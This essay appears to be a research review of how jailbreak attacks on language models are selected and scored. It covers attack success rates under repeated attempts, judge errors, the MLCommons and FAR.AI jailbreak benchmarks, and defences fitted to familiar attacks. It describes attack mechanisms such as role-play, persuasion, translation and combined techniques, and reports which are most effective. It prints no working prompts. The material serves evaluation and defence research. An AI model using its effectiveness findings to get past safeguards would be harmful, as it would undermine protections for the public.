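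Most of them would not qualify, however. Fang and colleagues considered only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, because they needed a published success rate to check against. This requirement is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it partly replaces a bias toward attacks with good code with a bias toward attacks tested on a popular benchmark. It would exclude an attack tested only on images, or a prompt posted on a forum without an experiment. The team's own comparison of all 30 attacks on ten models also uses AdvBench.

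Making the attacks easier to code would not reduce the compute needed to run them. The methods that needed a new attacking model for every request would still need one, and GCG would still take hundreds of steps for each prompt. Researchers who choose GCG so that readers can compare results with earlier papers would still have that reason.

The eight attacks that Jailbreak Foundry rebuilt from text can help show how much public code affects whether researchers adopt an attack. If the lack of code was the main obstacle, defence papers should start to use these attacks more than similar ones that still have no public code. If their use doesn't increase, researchers probably choose attacks more for familiarity than for convenience.

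## How the scoring rule changes which attack looks strongest

A high reported success rate is an obvious reason to choose an attack as a baseline, but studies can report very different rates for the same attack on the same model, as they did for GCG on Llama 2. The rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attack gets at each request and on what the judge counts as a success. Both can change how attacks rank as well as their scores.

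### One success in K attempts

Many studies count an attack as successful on a request if any of its attempts works. Nguyen and colleagues write this version of the ASR as

ASR = (1/*n*) Σ **1**[*J*(*q*ᵢ, *y*ᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one *t* ≤ *K*]

Here *n* is the number of requests, *q*ᵢ is a request, *y*ᵢₜ is the model's response on attempt *t*, *J* is the judge and *K* is the maximum number of attempts. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result is a share of requests, not of responses, so a model that refuses 99 of 100 attempts at each request can still have an ASR of 100%.

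When one success in *K* attempts is enough to count, extra attempts quickly raise the attack success rate (ASR) without making the attack itself any better. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, is about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392.

Requests also differ in difficulty, which an average success rate doesn't show. Suppose 20% of all single attempts succeed. If the model always answers the same 20 requests out of 100 and never answers the rest, the ASR stays at 20% however often the attacker tries. If every request works one time in five, 20 attempts raise the ASR to 99%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Llama 2 when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random. The success rate of single attempts stayed near 20% except at the highest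 temperatures, but the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

### Comparing different quantities

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many ASR comparisons are invalid, and they distinguish two causes. The rates may measure different quantities, so comparing them proves little even if both are accurate. Or they may measure the same quantity badly, for instance because the judge makes mistakes.

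Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of comparing different quantities involves GCG and Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings a model uses to generate text. Its developers reported success rates on a Llama 2 model of 89% for their attack and 31% for GCG. But GCG got one response per request, at the end of its search, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these success rates.

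An attack that gets many attempts should at least beat asking the plain question equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests from *JailbreakRadar* to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks in *JailbreakRadar* had scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but some elaborate attacks may do no better than repeating the plain request.

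Many of those requests were also not very harmful. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules.

Papers can even define "ASR" differently. *GuidedBench* (2025) checks each response against a list of points that a full answer should contain, and defines ASR as the average share of points covered. A score of 50% could then mean that every answer was half complete, whereas in most papers it means that half the requests succeeded.

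### Why StrongREJECT looks beyond refusals

Early papers often used keyword matching, which counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals such as "I'm sorry". This takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it can count nonsense as a success along with useful answers.

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues proposed a stricter judge because they thought jailbreak papers routinely exaggerated their results. One paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues repeated its published example, the responses began much like the published one but contained nothing useful.

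StrongREJECT gives a language model the original request, the response and written scoring instructions. The model decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal always scores zero. A non-refusal rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A vague and unconvincing answer can also score zero, even if the model didn't refuse.

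Souly and colleagues compared the StrongREJECT judge with people's ratings of 1,361 responses, most of them to jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored the responses 0.48 too high on average, and StrongREJECT only 0.01 too high. They also used each method to rank the jailbreaks by their success on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.85 for StrongREJECT and 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier, but −0.39 for keyword matching. The attacks that keyword matching ranked highest therefore tended to be among the weaker ones in the human ranking.

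Their explanation is that jailbreaks often make a model less capable. They tried 37 jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which would have answered the plain requests. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of this model's answers. GPT-4o also did worse on ordinary exam questions disguised with the same jailbreaks. Keyword matching gives an attack full credit for such degraded answers.

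### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, using 50 AdvBench requests and three judges. The first judge was keyword matching, and the second was an existing classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. The third was Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions, and the researchers counted its scores above 0.5 as successes. The table gives each attack's average across the three target models.

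| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting (repeated rephrasing) | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
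| In-context attack (harmful examples) | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation into less common languages ranks first under keyword matching and last under StrongREJECT's criteria. A team that picked its three strongest attacks by keyword matching would test translation, PAIR and rewriting, while one that used StrongREJECT's criteria would test PAP, DeepInception and AutoDAN. GCG always ranks third or fourth (tied for fourth under keyword matching), so its rank depends much less on the judge.

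Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final translated responses and found that 31 only turned the request back into English, without refusing or helping. As with Zulu in *JailbreakRadar*, the small target models may be bad at these languages, so the 2.7% is weak evidence about models that know them.

Which judge is more lenient also depends on the attack. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, but it counted far more successes for translation than the StrongREJECT-style judge did.

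*How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found a similar contrast. The case with its highest keyword score, 94%, had its lowest StrongREJECT score, 3.5%.

Nguyen and colleagues then kept the StrongREJECT-style judge but changed the number of attempts each attack got. On Vicuna, rewriting had originally scored 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and DeepInception had scored 32% with one response per request. When they cut rewriting to a single search of up to five rounds and gave DeepInception five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%, reversing their order. But rewriting lost starting points as well as attempts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of attempts.

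They also sent Llama 2 the 50 requests 100 times each without a jailbreak. A single attempt had produced no successes under any judge. With 100 attempts, the ASR was 100% by keywords, 80% by the classifier, 50% by StrongREJECT's criteria and about 42% by an informal reading of the responses. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text, but a model that refuses a request once may still comply on a later attempt.

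The target models are mostly old, and all are far smaller than current commercial systems. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the whole experiment or test for statistical significance. Translation's fall from 144 successes out of 150 to four is too large to be chance. Both gaps between rewriting and DeepInception exceed three standard errors if the requests are treated as random samples, although repeated runs might vary. Smaller differences, such as DeepInception's lead over AutoDAN of one success out of 150, deserve no weight. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for PAP and guided PAIR's search, which may have helped those attacks. Nobody had checked its judgments against human labels in this setting.

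### When the judge is wrong

A judge's mistakes do more than add noise. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

expected ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

where *α* is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Suppose two attacks both truly succeed half the time. If the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on one attack's responses, it reports 60%. If the rates are 76% and 16% on the other's, it reports 46%. The judge is 80% accurate in both cases, yet one attack appears 14 points stronger.

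*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how far judges disagree on identical responses. The test used 330 responses that GPT-4o mini gave to jailbreaks, excluding plain refusals, and people judged 73 of them (22%) to be real successes. The paper's reported error rates imply an ASR of 92% under the judge from *JailbreakRadar*, 34% under a version of HarmBench's judge and about 8% under StrongREJECT.

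Researchers disagree about what counts as a successful jailbreak, which explains some of the difference in their results. Chu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 94.84% for the *JailbreakRadar* judge against their own human labels, while Huang and colleagues measured 29.09%. The judge counts partial information or a stated willingness to help as success, whereas Huang and colleagues required a complete answer.

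Huang and colleagues' own judge, JailMeter, extracts the parts of a response that bear on the original request, refines the extract over several rounds, and judges only the result. It was 97.27% accurate on the 330 responses. When they used a smaller version of the judge to rescore 11 attacks on 12 models, some attacks did much worse than their original papers had reported. These attacks tended to rephrase or split up the request until the model was answering a different question.

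Identifying a judge, however, requires naming the model that runs it as well as its scoring instructions. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested StrongREJECT on the same 330 responses and found it 93.0% accurate, compared with 80.9% in Huang and colleagues' test. The difference is bigger than it looks, because a judge that labeled every attack a failure would score 78%. Mu ran the instructions on a Qwen model. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, and when they switched to GPT-5.1, a more capable model, StrongREJECT missed every successful attack. JailMeter did worse than StrongREJECT in Mu's test, even though JailMeter's own team had built the dataset. Mu's data are all in English, so they can't show which judge is right about translation attacks.

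Dedicated classifiers may be steadier judges than general chat models. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that HarmBench's classifier caught 97% of the real successes among 596 labelled responses, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. The classifier also counted some failures as successes, which inflated the attack success rate (ASR) by about 17% in relative terms.

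Repeated attempts make a judge's false positives much more damaging, because a single one is enough to count the attack as a success. Best-of-N, an attack from 2024, retries a request with small random changes, up to 10,000 times in some tests. If a judge wrongly accepted one in 10,000 failed attempts, independently each time, then after 10,000 attempts it would report a success for about 63% of the requests on which the attack never worked.

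*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that the scoring rule changes which attack looks strongest in practice. Its team collected human labels for 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT's classifier version had accepted, and counted only 1,437 as harmful. In one comparison, on the small model Gemma 3 1B, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its accepted responses that were harmful. This correction suits an attack that stops at the first accepted response. It can understate the success of an attack that collects several, because each additional response raises the chance that at least one is harmful. The team also didn't label rejected responses, so the correction can't account for harmful responses that the judge missed.

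### Did a bad score make an attack standard?

GCG's original paper measured success by checking responses for refusal keywords. The attack's success rate on Llama 2 was much lower in HarmBench and JailbreakBench, though these benchmarks used different requests as well as different judges. Researchers who adopted GCG before HarmBench probably relied on a score that was too high. But GCG was still the most effective attack on the more robust models of the time when scored with HarmBench's classifier, which agrees fairly well with human judgments. Its place on the early lists therefore had better support than keyword matching.

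PAIR also remains strong under StrongREJECT, where Souly and colleagues found that it and PAP were the most effective of the 37 jailbreaks they tested. PAIR's poor result in the test by Nguyen and colleagues is weak evidence against it, because it had far fewer attempts there than in JailbreakBench. Researchers also seem to have been right to drop the attacks they did. PEZ, for example, did badly in both the AdvBench paper and HarmBench, which used different judges.

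PAP is the most likely case of an attack being left out of comparisons because of a low score. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which keyword matching gave a version of PAP 0% on every model, while another judge gave it up to 43%. PAP also came first under StrongREJECT's criteria in the table above, yet only two of the six early and recent comparisons counted earlier included it. However, no team is known to have omitted PAP because of a low score, and the fact that its specially trained model was not public would explain its absence equally well. Translation had high published scores but still wasn't included in HarmBench or JailbreakBench. StrongREJECT's criticism of it can't explain HarmBench's omission, because StrongREJECT came out slightly later than HarmBench.

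No attack clearly became standard, or fell out of use, because of a score that later judges overturned. Best-of-N comes closest, but the evidence against it is a single comparison on one small model. To prove such a case, we would need to know which score each team relied on, which papers rarely report. We would also need the original responses so that a newer judge could rescore them. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records from earlier ones weren't detailed enough.

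JailbreakBench saved its prompts and responses, so someone could rescore them with several current judges at little cost and see whether random search still beats PAIR and GCG.

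## How two industry standards choose their attacks

The research benchmarks of 2023 and 2024 ran mostly well-known attacks, and their builders seldom explained the choice. Two newer tests have written selection rules. MLCommons, an industry consortium, has developed its Jailbreak Benchmark through three versions since October 2025 and tries to represent every main kind of single-prompt attack. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards in August 2026 to test whether a model can withstand attacks that are cheap and easy to find.

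### Version 0.5 and the resilience gap

For version 0.5, MLCommons used jailbreaks that were "public (widely shared and known)", so popularity was openly part of the selection. MLCommons took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, its general safety benchmark, and sent them to each model first in plain form and then as jailbreaks. The same judge scored both sets of responses, and the difference between the two scores is the resilience gap:

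resilience gap = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

The non-violating rate (NVR) is the share of responses that the judge considers acceptable. If jailbreaks lower a model's NVR from 90% to 70%, the gap is 20 percentage points. Its ASR would be 30%, because ASR doesn't subtract the 10% of plain requests that the model answered harmfully without any jailbreak.

The gap means little without the baseline. A model that falls from 60% to 55% under attack has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 90%, but it is far less safe. The gap can also be negative if a model behaves better under attack. Maple and colleagues note that developers can cause this by training a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside it is harmless.

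The text models in version 0.5 had an average gap of 19.8 points. But the benchmark sorted its attacks under loose descriptive labels, so users couldn't tell which mechanisms a model resisted.

### Six requirements for a taxonomy

Version 0.7, from February 2026, was meant to fix this. MLCommons stressed that it was not a benchmark release, and the paper contains a taxonomy and a method but no scores. Maple and colleagues withheld the scores because they had not yet measured how the judge's accuracy varied across types of attack.

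The taxonomy had to meet six requirements:

1. It covers only what an attacker can do with a single prompt.
2. Its top level sorts attacks by mechanism, not by the harm they cause.
3. Every prompt belongs to exactly one of the lowest-level categories.
4. Each category splits into smaller ones by a single rule.
5. Every category contains real prompts that testers can run.
6. The categories cover all the main kinds of attack.

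The sixth requirement addresses the team's own complaint that widely publicised styles dominate test sets. The third makes results easier to compare, since two laboratories should classify a prompt in the same way, but it excludes from the taxonomy any prompt that mixes several mechanisms with none dominant. Maple and colleagues left such prompts for later versions.

They also checked eight earlier taxonomies and attack collections against the requirements. None met more than three, while their own met all six. The comparison favors their own work, because they wrote the requirements for the benchmark they wanted to build.

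The team drafted the taxonomy's categories from existing schemes and practitioners' knowledge. They then tried to sort known attacks into these categories, and split, merged or redefined them until each attack fitted in one place. The taxonomy has four families: small changes to the wording, encodings and unusual formats, explicit instructions to ignore the rules or play a role, and unusual arrangements of the parts of a prompt. These divide into eight categories and 17 mechanisms.

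### What could enter the collection

To collect known attacks, the team systematically searched Google Scholar, IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and arXiv for work first made public between 2015 and 2025. The team also checked volunteer-maintained lists of attacks on GitHub, because some important jailbreaks had circulated among practitioners before anyone wrote a paper about them.

A source had to be in English, describe at least one attack in scope and give enough detail to classify it. The team prioritised sources that stated a threat model, tested safety-trained models, released reproducible artifacts such as code, or measured how often the attack worked. These criteria are good signs of quality, but they also favour attacks that earlier benchmark builders found easy to use.

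The English-only rule excludes attacks described only in other languages. The test requests also start out in English, and the paper excludes multilingual attacks from its scope. Yet its explanation of the sixth requirement lists translation among the kinds of attack a taxonomy should cover. This inconsistency is unfortunate because HarmBench and JailbreakBench both started without a translation attack.

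Attacks could also enter without going through the search. This required the security working group to agree that an attack had at least one of the following:

- substantial coverage in reputable media or incident reports
- rapid uptake among practitioners, for instance in vendors' warnings or major open-source projects
- explicit interest from outside bodies in benchmarking or standardising it

The rule has a sensible purpose, since a benchmark that waited for papers about prompts like DAN would be testing outdated attacks. Maple and colleagues also record these attacks separately so that they don't distort the literature sample. Still, the rule makes publicity an official reason to include an attack, and its third condition is circular because an attack can enter one benchmark when the builders of another are interested in it.

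The taxonomy's mechanisms fall into three tiers, and an attack in the collection counts towards the reported results only if it is in Tier 1. Tiers 2 and 3 support wider research and later expansion. The team wanted Tier 1 to combine a broad range of mechanisms with high-quality implementations, but these aims can conflict when an unusual attack has poor code.

Some gaps are deliberate. The limit to a single prompt excludes gradual-escalation attacks such as Crescendo. Version 0.7 also leaves out instructions hidden in documents or tool outputs, and attacks that mainly deceive people. Maple and colleagues explain most of these exclusions by saying that such attacks are hard to test in the same controlled way, not that they are less dangerous.

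### The models and requests in version 1.0

Version 1.0 followed in October 2026 and was the first to apply the whole method. Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. To choose them, they ranked the chat models available from the hosting company Together AI by the previous month's downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and took the top model from each developer in two size classes. They planned to test ten, but two became unusable when Together AI changed its service.

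Including closed models would have required sending the prompts to their developers, whose terms of service may also forbid this kind of testing. Leaving these models out matters because most people use systems such as ChatGPT and Claude.

The 264 harmful requests came from about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts. The team ran these on 12 models and kept the requests that at least two models had answered unsafely. From what remained in each of 11 hazard categories, they took the 75 requests that the most models had handled safely. Two people then picked 24 of the 75, preferring short, direct requests that were easy to rewrite. Favoring requests that models handled safely is reasonable, because a jailbreak can only be measured where there is a refusal to overcome. But the baseline therefore applies only to these 264 requests and doesn't measure how often the models answer unsafely in ordinary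 use.

### Tuning the attacks

The team implemented 12 attacks, at least one from each of the taxonomy's eight categories. They dropped one from the analysis because the judge couldn't score it properly, which left 11 attacks in seven categories. Since each attack counts towards only one of the 17 mechanisms, at least six mechanisms have no results.

Most attacks have settings that make them stronger or weaker. For each attack, the team tried the documented settings on about 15 separate requests and three models (Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 7B), then kept the settings that succeeded most often. This makes the benchmark less likely to test a weak version of an attack, but with so few requests, the choice between settings of similar strength was probably due to luck. All three models date from early 2025 or before, and the settings that work best on them may not work best on models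 from 2026.

Qwen2.5 7B helped write the prompts for one attack and was also one of the eight models in the final test. Maple and colleagues discovered this second overlap only after running the test. They warn that this model's gap may be too large, but calculate that removing the attack would not change the model's grade.

Maple and colleagues couldn't always reproduce the success rates that the original papers reported. They suggest several reasons: papers define success differently, attacks tuned to one model often fail on others, and some attacks were several years old, so their original targets may have been easier to jailbreak than current models. They don't name the attacks or say how far the results fell short, so other researchers can't use the finding to decide which baselines to retire.

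### A gap that comes from the small models

Across all eight models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a resilience gap of 7.57 points. The gap was 19.8 points in version 0.5, but the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed, so the smaller gap doesn't show that models became safer.

The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. The overall average was 7.57, so the five larger models must have averaged about zero. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one. The data don't show why. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or the judge may have misread disguised answers.

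The rise was largest for the hazards that models normally refuse most reliably. Unsafe responses about violent crime went from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about indiscriminate weapons from 3.65% to 17.85%. The baselines come from small samples, however. The 1.56% for violent crime is three unsafe responses out of 192, from 24 requests to each of eight models.

The judge is a bigger worry because, on 859 responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it should report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9% for any model, even one whose responses were all safe. The benchmark reported only 18.65%, so the error rates can't hold for its responses as a whole, and nobody can use them to correct that figure. Perhaps the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Maple and colleagues advise against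 treating the absolute rates as precise, and prefer grades that compare each model with a fixed reference model.

### FAR.AI's minimum bar

FAR.AI's standard is deliberately one-sided. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Leaderboard* that failing it shows a model lacks defences that other developers already use, but passing it does not show that the model is secure. A model fails if any known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets it to give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

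The list contains 67 techniques. Timm and colleagues took them from papers, public code and informal communities such as forums and chat servers, and added a few of their own. They mostly kept the idea behind a technique but wrote a new version, because developers tend to block the exact prompts that circulate. Of the 67 techniques, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own. The other 44 strengthen a prompt, change its format or continue the conversation with a fixed message.

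An attacker can combine these techniques in more than 100 million valid ways. Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 combinations. They generated 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500 by hand. Both sets covered the 23 main techniques about evenly, so no single technique could dominate the test.

Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that search for a working prompt by repeatedly querying the target or examining its internals. This excludes GCG, the most standard attack, and PAIR and TAP fit the same description. Running each search against a live model for many combinations and requests would have cost too much, though Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

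The 360 harmful requests cover five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half are technical requests that outside experts reviewed, and half state a harmful purpose more openly. A combination first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of another 24. Combinations that passed both rounds were tested on all 72. If a combination worked on at least 75% of those, it counted as a "universal jailbreak" for that model and domain.

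| Flagship model (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The expert set was half the size of the random one, so the counts understate how much expertise helped. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Both methods exposed the same weak spots, since the ten pairs of model and domain ranked in nearly the same order by success rate.

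The two zeros are good results and show that developers can meet the standard, but some listed combinations may still work. If none of 1,000 random tries succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual 95% limit of three divided by the number of tries. At that rate, roughly 300,000 out of 100 million combinations would work.

A narrower jailbreak can also do damage without reaching the 75% threshold. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 a few days after its launch.

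FAR.AI's judge errs mainly in the opposite direction from MLCommons' judge. It wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of successful ones. If these errors fell evenly across jailbreaks, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of successes, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only 67%. These misses may partly explain why random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology for any of the four models. They can't fully explain it, because ten of the expert's combinations did pass in biology against the older Grok 4.3.

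### The price of a jailbreak

The costs in the table are simple averages. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would expect to pay for a single universal jailbreak in a particular domain:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before a success × attempts per candidate

The estimate assumes an attacker who saves effort by testing each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, dropping it if fewer than half work, and running the rest on about a hundred. It also adjusts for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick give an attacker fewer real chances than ten different tricks.

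In the four domains other than biology, the result was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Where the team found no universal jailbreak for a model in a domain, they gave a lower limit of $14,200, also based on the rule of three. This limit depends on how many candidates they tried as well as on the model's defences, so it is not an estimate of the price.

The dollar amounts assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and picks combinations at random. Someone without the software would pay more, and a skilled attacker might need far fewer tries. The ranking of the models is more robust than the amounts, and it stayed the same when the team varied the assumptions.

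Cost is a useful addition to the ASR, because an attacker who can retry cheaply doesn't need a high success rate.

### Where popularity comes back

MLCommons' categories correct part of the problem that Maple and colleagues identified. If a test drew attacks in proportion to how often people write about them, role-play could easily leave little room for other attacks. A quota for each category prevents this, and readers can see how well each mechanism worked.

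The quota doesn't decide which attack represents a category, though. The version 1.0 paper calls its attacks "representative" and takes them from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, but it gives no rule for choosing between two candidates in the same category. Popularity has already influenced which attacks were collected, through the GitHub lists and the rule for high-profile attacks. It can also affect this choice, because the best-known candidate usually has the best code and the most published results. MLCommons has invited people to submit new techniques, which could reduce popularity's influence if the submissions include mechanisms that few people have studied.

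The choice of models also relies on popularity, measured by download counts. That is easier to defend, since a weakness in a widely used model can affect more people. But selecting by downloads also keeps old models in the test, such as Qwen2.5 7B, which came out in 2024.

In version 1.0, the familiar styles were also among the most effective. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap a request in a structured format 32.8% of the time. Encoding, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small changes of wording each worked between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time, barely above the rate for plain requests. A test made up mostly of role-play attacks would therefore have made these models look worse.

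This is some evidence that role-play became standard because it works, but it is fairly weak. Each category contained only one or a few attacks, and the judge's accuracy may have differed across categories. Encoding attacks may have failed because some models couldn't decode the requests. If so, they could become more dangerous as models improve, and a benchmark that dropped them for their low scores would miss the change.

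FAR.AI doesn't try to correct for popularity, which is mostly right for a minimum bar. Careless or unskilled attackers will use attacks that anyone can find, so a developer has no good excuse for failing to stop those attacks. FAR.AI also omits GCG, which suggests that it chose attacks to suit a particular threat, a person with a small budget, rather than just for their fame in the literature.

FAR.AI explains its list of 67 techniques less well than MLCommons explains its own. Timm and colleagues describe where they looked, but they give no search procedure and no rule for when a technique is accessible enough to include. Another team could follow this description and get a different list. At least five of the techniques made no useful difference or slightly reduced success in the random test, so FAR.AI did not simply select the strongest ones.

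The two tests also differ on mixed attacks. MLCommons assigns each attack to one dominant mechanism. This makes it easier to see which mechanism a defence fails to cover, but it could miss a model that resists each technique alone and fails against two together. FAR.AI's results suggest that real attackers would combine several techniques, and that a skilled person can do so very effectively.

### Secret lists and outside checking

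MLCommons does not reveal which attacks it used. It also withholds the rewritten prompts, the code and the models that make up its judge. Maple and colleagues say this is because the material could help attackers, and because developers could train their models to pass the test without making them more robust in general.

The first reason is strong for tuned prompts and working code, but weaker for the names of the attacks, which all come from existing work. The second applies to names as well, because a developer who knew the list could prepare for just a dozen attacks. Without the list, developers have to prepare for the whole literature, which is much closer to what a benchmark should encourage.

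Version 0.7 criticised benchmarks whose coverage outside auditors could not verify. MLCommons keeps its own list of attacks secret, so it is hard to check whether it has solved that problem. An ordinary reader can't tell whether the role-play category contains a famous old prompt that developers blocked years ago or a new one. Outsiders also can't tell whether an attack fell short of its published success rate because models had improved or because the new code had a mistake. JailbreakBench's public records allow other researchers to investigate questions like these.

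Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions. So far, one of MLCommons' member organisations has reviewed the attack code under this arrangement. However, the consortium's contributors include people from companies that develop AI models. The version 1.0 paper has at least one author who works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models are Google's. There is no sign that this influenced the results, but a review by people with no stake in the rankings would be more convincing.

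FAR.AI takes a similar approach. The public report gives the number of techniques of each type and describes the testing in detail, but it doesn't name the most effective techniques. Before publication, Timm and colleagues sent the full version to leading AI companies so they could correct errors and fix weaknesses. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full version. Independent researchers without a track record probably can't get it, which is a pity, since many jailbreaks come from them.

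AI Frontiers argues that the public should learn that a jailbreak exists once it is safe to say so, and that outsiders often have no good way to report one to the developer. Disclosing that a weakness exists is much less risky than publishing the method, and FAR.AI's leaderboard already discloses weaknesses for whole models.

MLCommons could disclose more without revealing much about its current attacks. It could publish how many attacks it ran for each of the 17 mechanisms, which would show gaps in coverage without identifying the attacks. It could also name the attacks in each version once a later version has replaced it, as 0DIN does with jailbreaks that no longer work. Developers would learn the names too late to train for that version of the test, and researchers could check how many of the attacks were the familiar ones from 2023.

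## How defences come to fit the attacks they are tested on

People who propose a defence usually choose which attacks to test it against, often before they finish building it. They can then keep adjusting the defence until it stops those attacks. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret partly to prevent this, but most research papers use attacks that anyone can download.

### From familiar baselines to fitted defences

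The suspected loop starts with reviewers, who expect a new defence to be tested against well-known attacks. Researchers therefore run those attacks and improve the defence until most of the attacks fail. The next team then has to run the same attacks to show that its defence beats the published results.

We have little direct evidence of what reviewers demand. Some conferences, including ICLR, publish their reviews, so someone could count how often reviewers ask for GCG or PAIR by name. Authors' reasons for choosing attacks are easier to find. *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) chose "the most widely used jailbreak attacks", including GCG, AutoDAN and TAP, though its list also has translation and multi-turn attacks. *KG-DF* (2025) tested three attacks it calls "representative", among them PAIR and TAP. It took its requests from AdvBench, and its targets included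 Vicuna and Llama 2.

Comparisons between defences help keep the same attacks standard. *JBShield* (2025) reported cutting the average success rate of various attacks from 61% to 2%. Later that year, *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) compared its method with JBShield and two other defences, using AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, a variant of GCG and one newer attack.

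Some researchers train a defence on the same kinds of attack they later use to test it. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025), Candogan, Wu and colleagues built a detector that examines the probabilities a model gives to the first few words of its answer. Jailbreaks tend to make the model less certain about those words. For Vicuna, the team trained the detector on 590 jailbreaks from GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and PAP, then tested it on 875 others from the same four attacks. No prompt was in both sets, so the test fairly measures whether the detector recognises new prompts from attacks it was trained on, but not how it handles unfamiliar attacks.

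Authors can also fit a defence to a test without training on it. Suppose a team tries 20 designs, each of which would stop 70% of jailbreaks overall, and keeps the one that does best on a fixed set of 50 prompts. If chance alone decides which prompts each design misses, the chosen design will stop about 82% of the set on average, although it is no better than the other 19.

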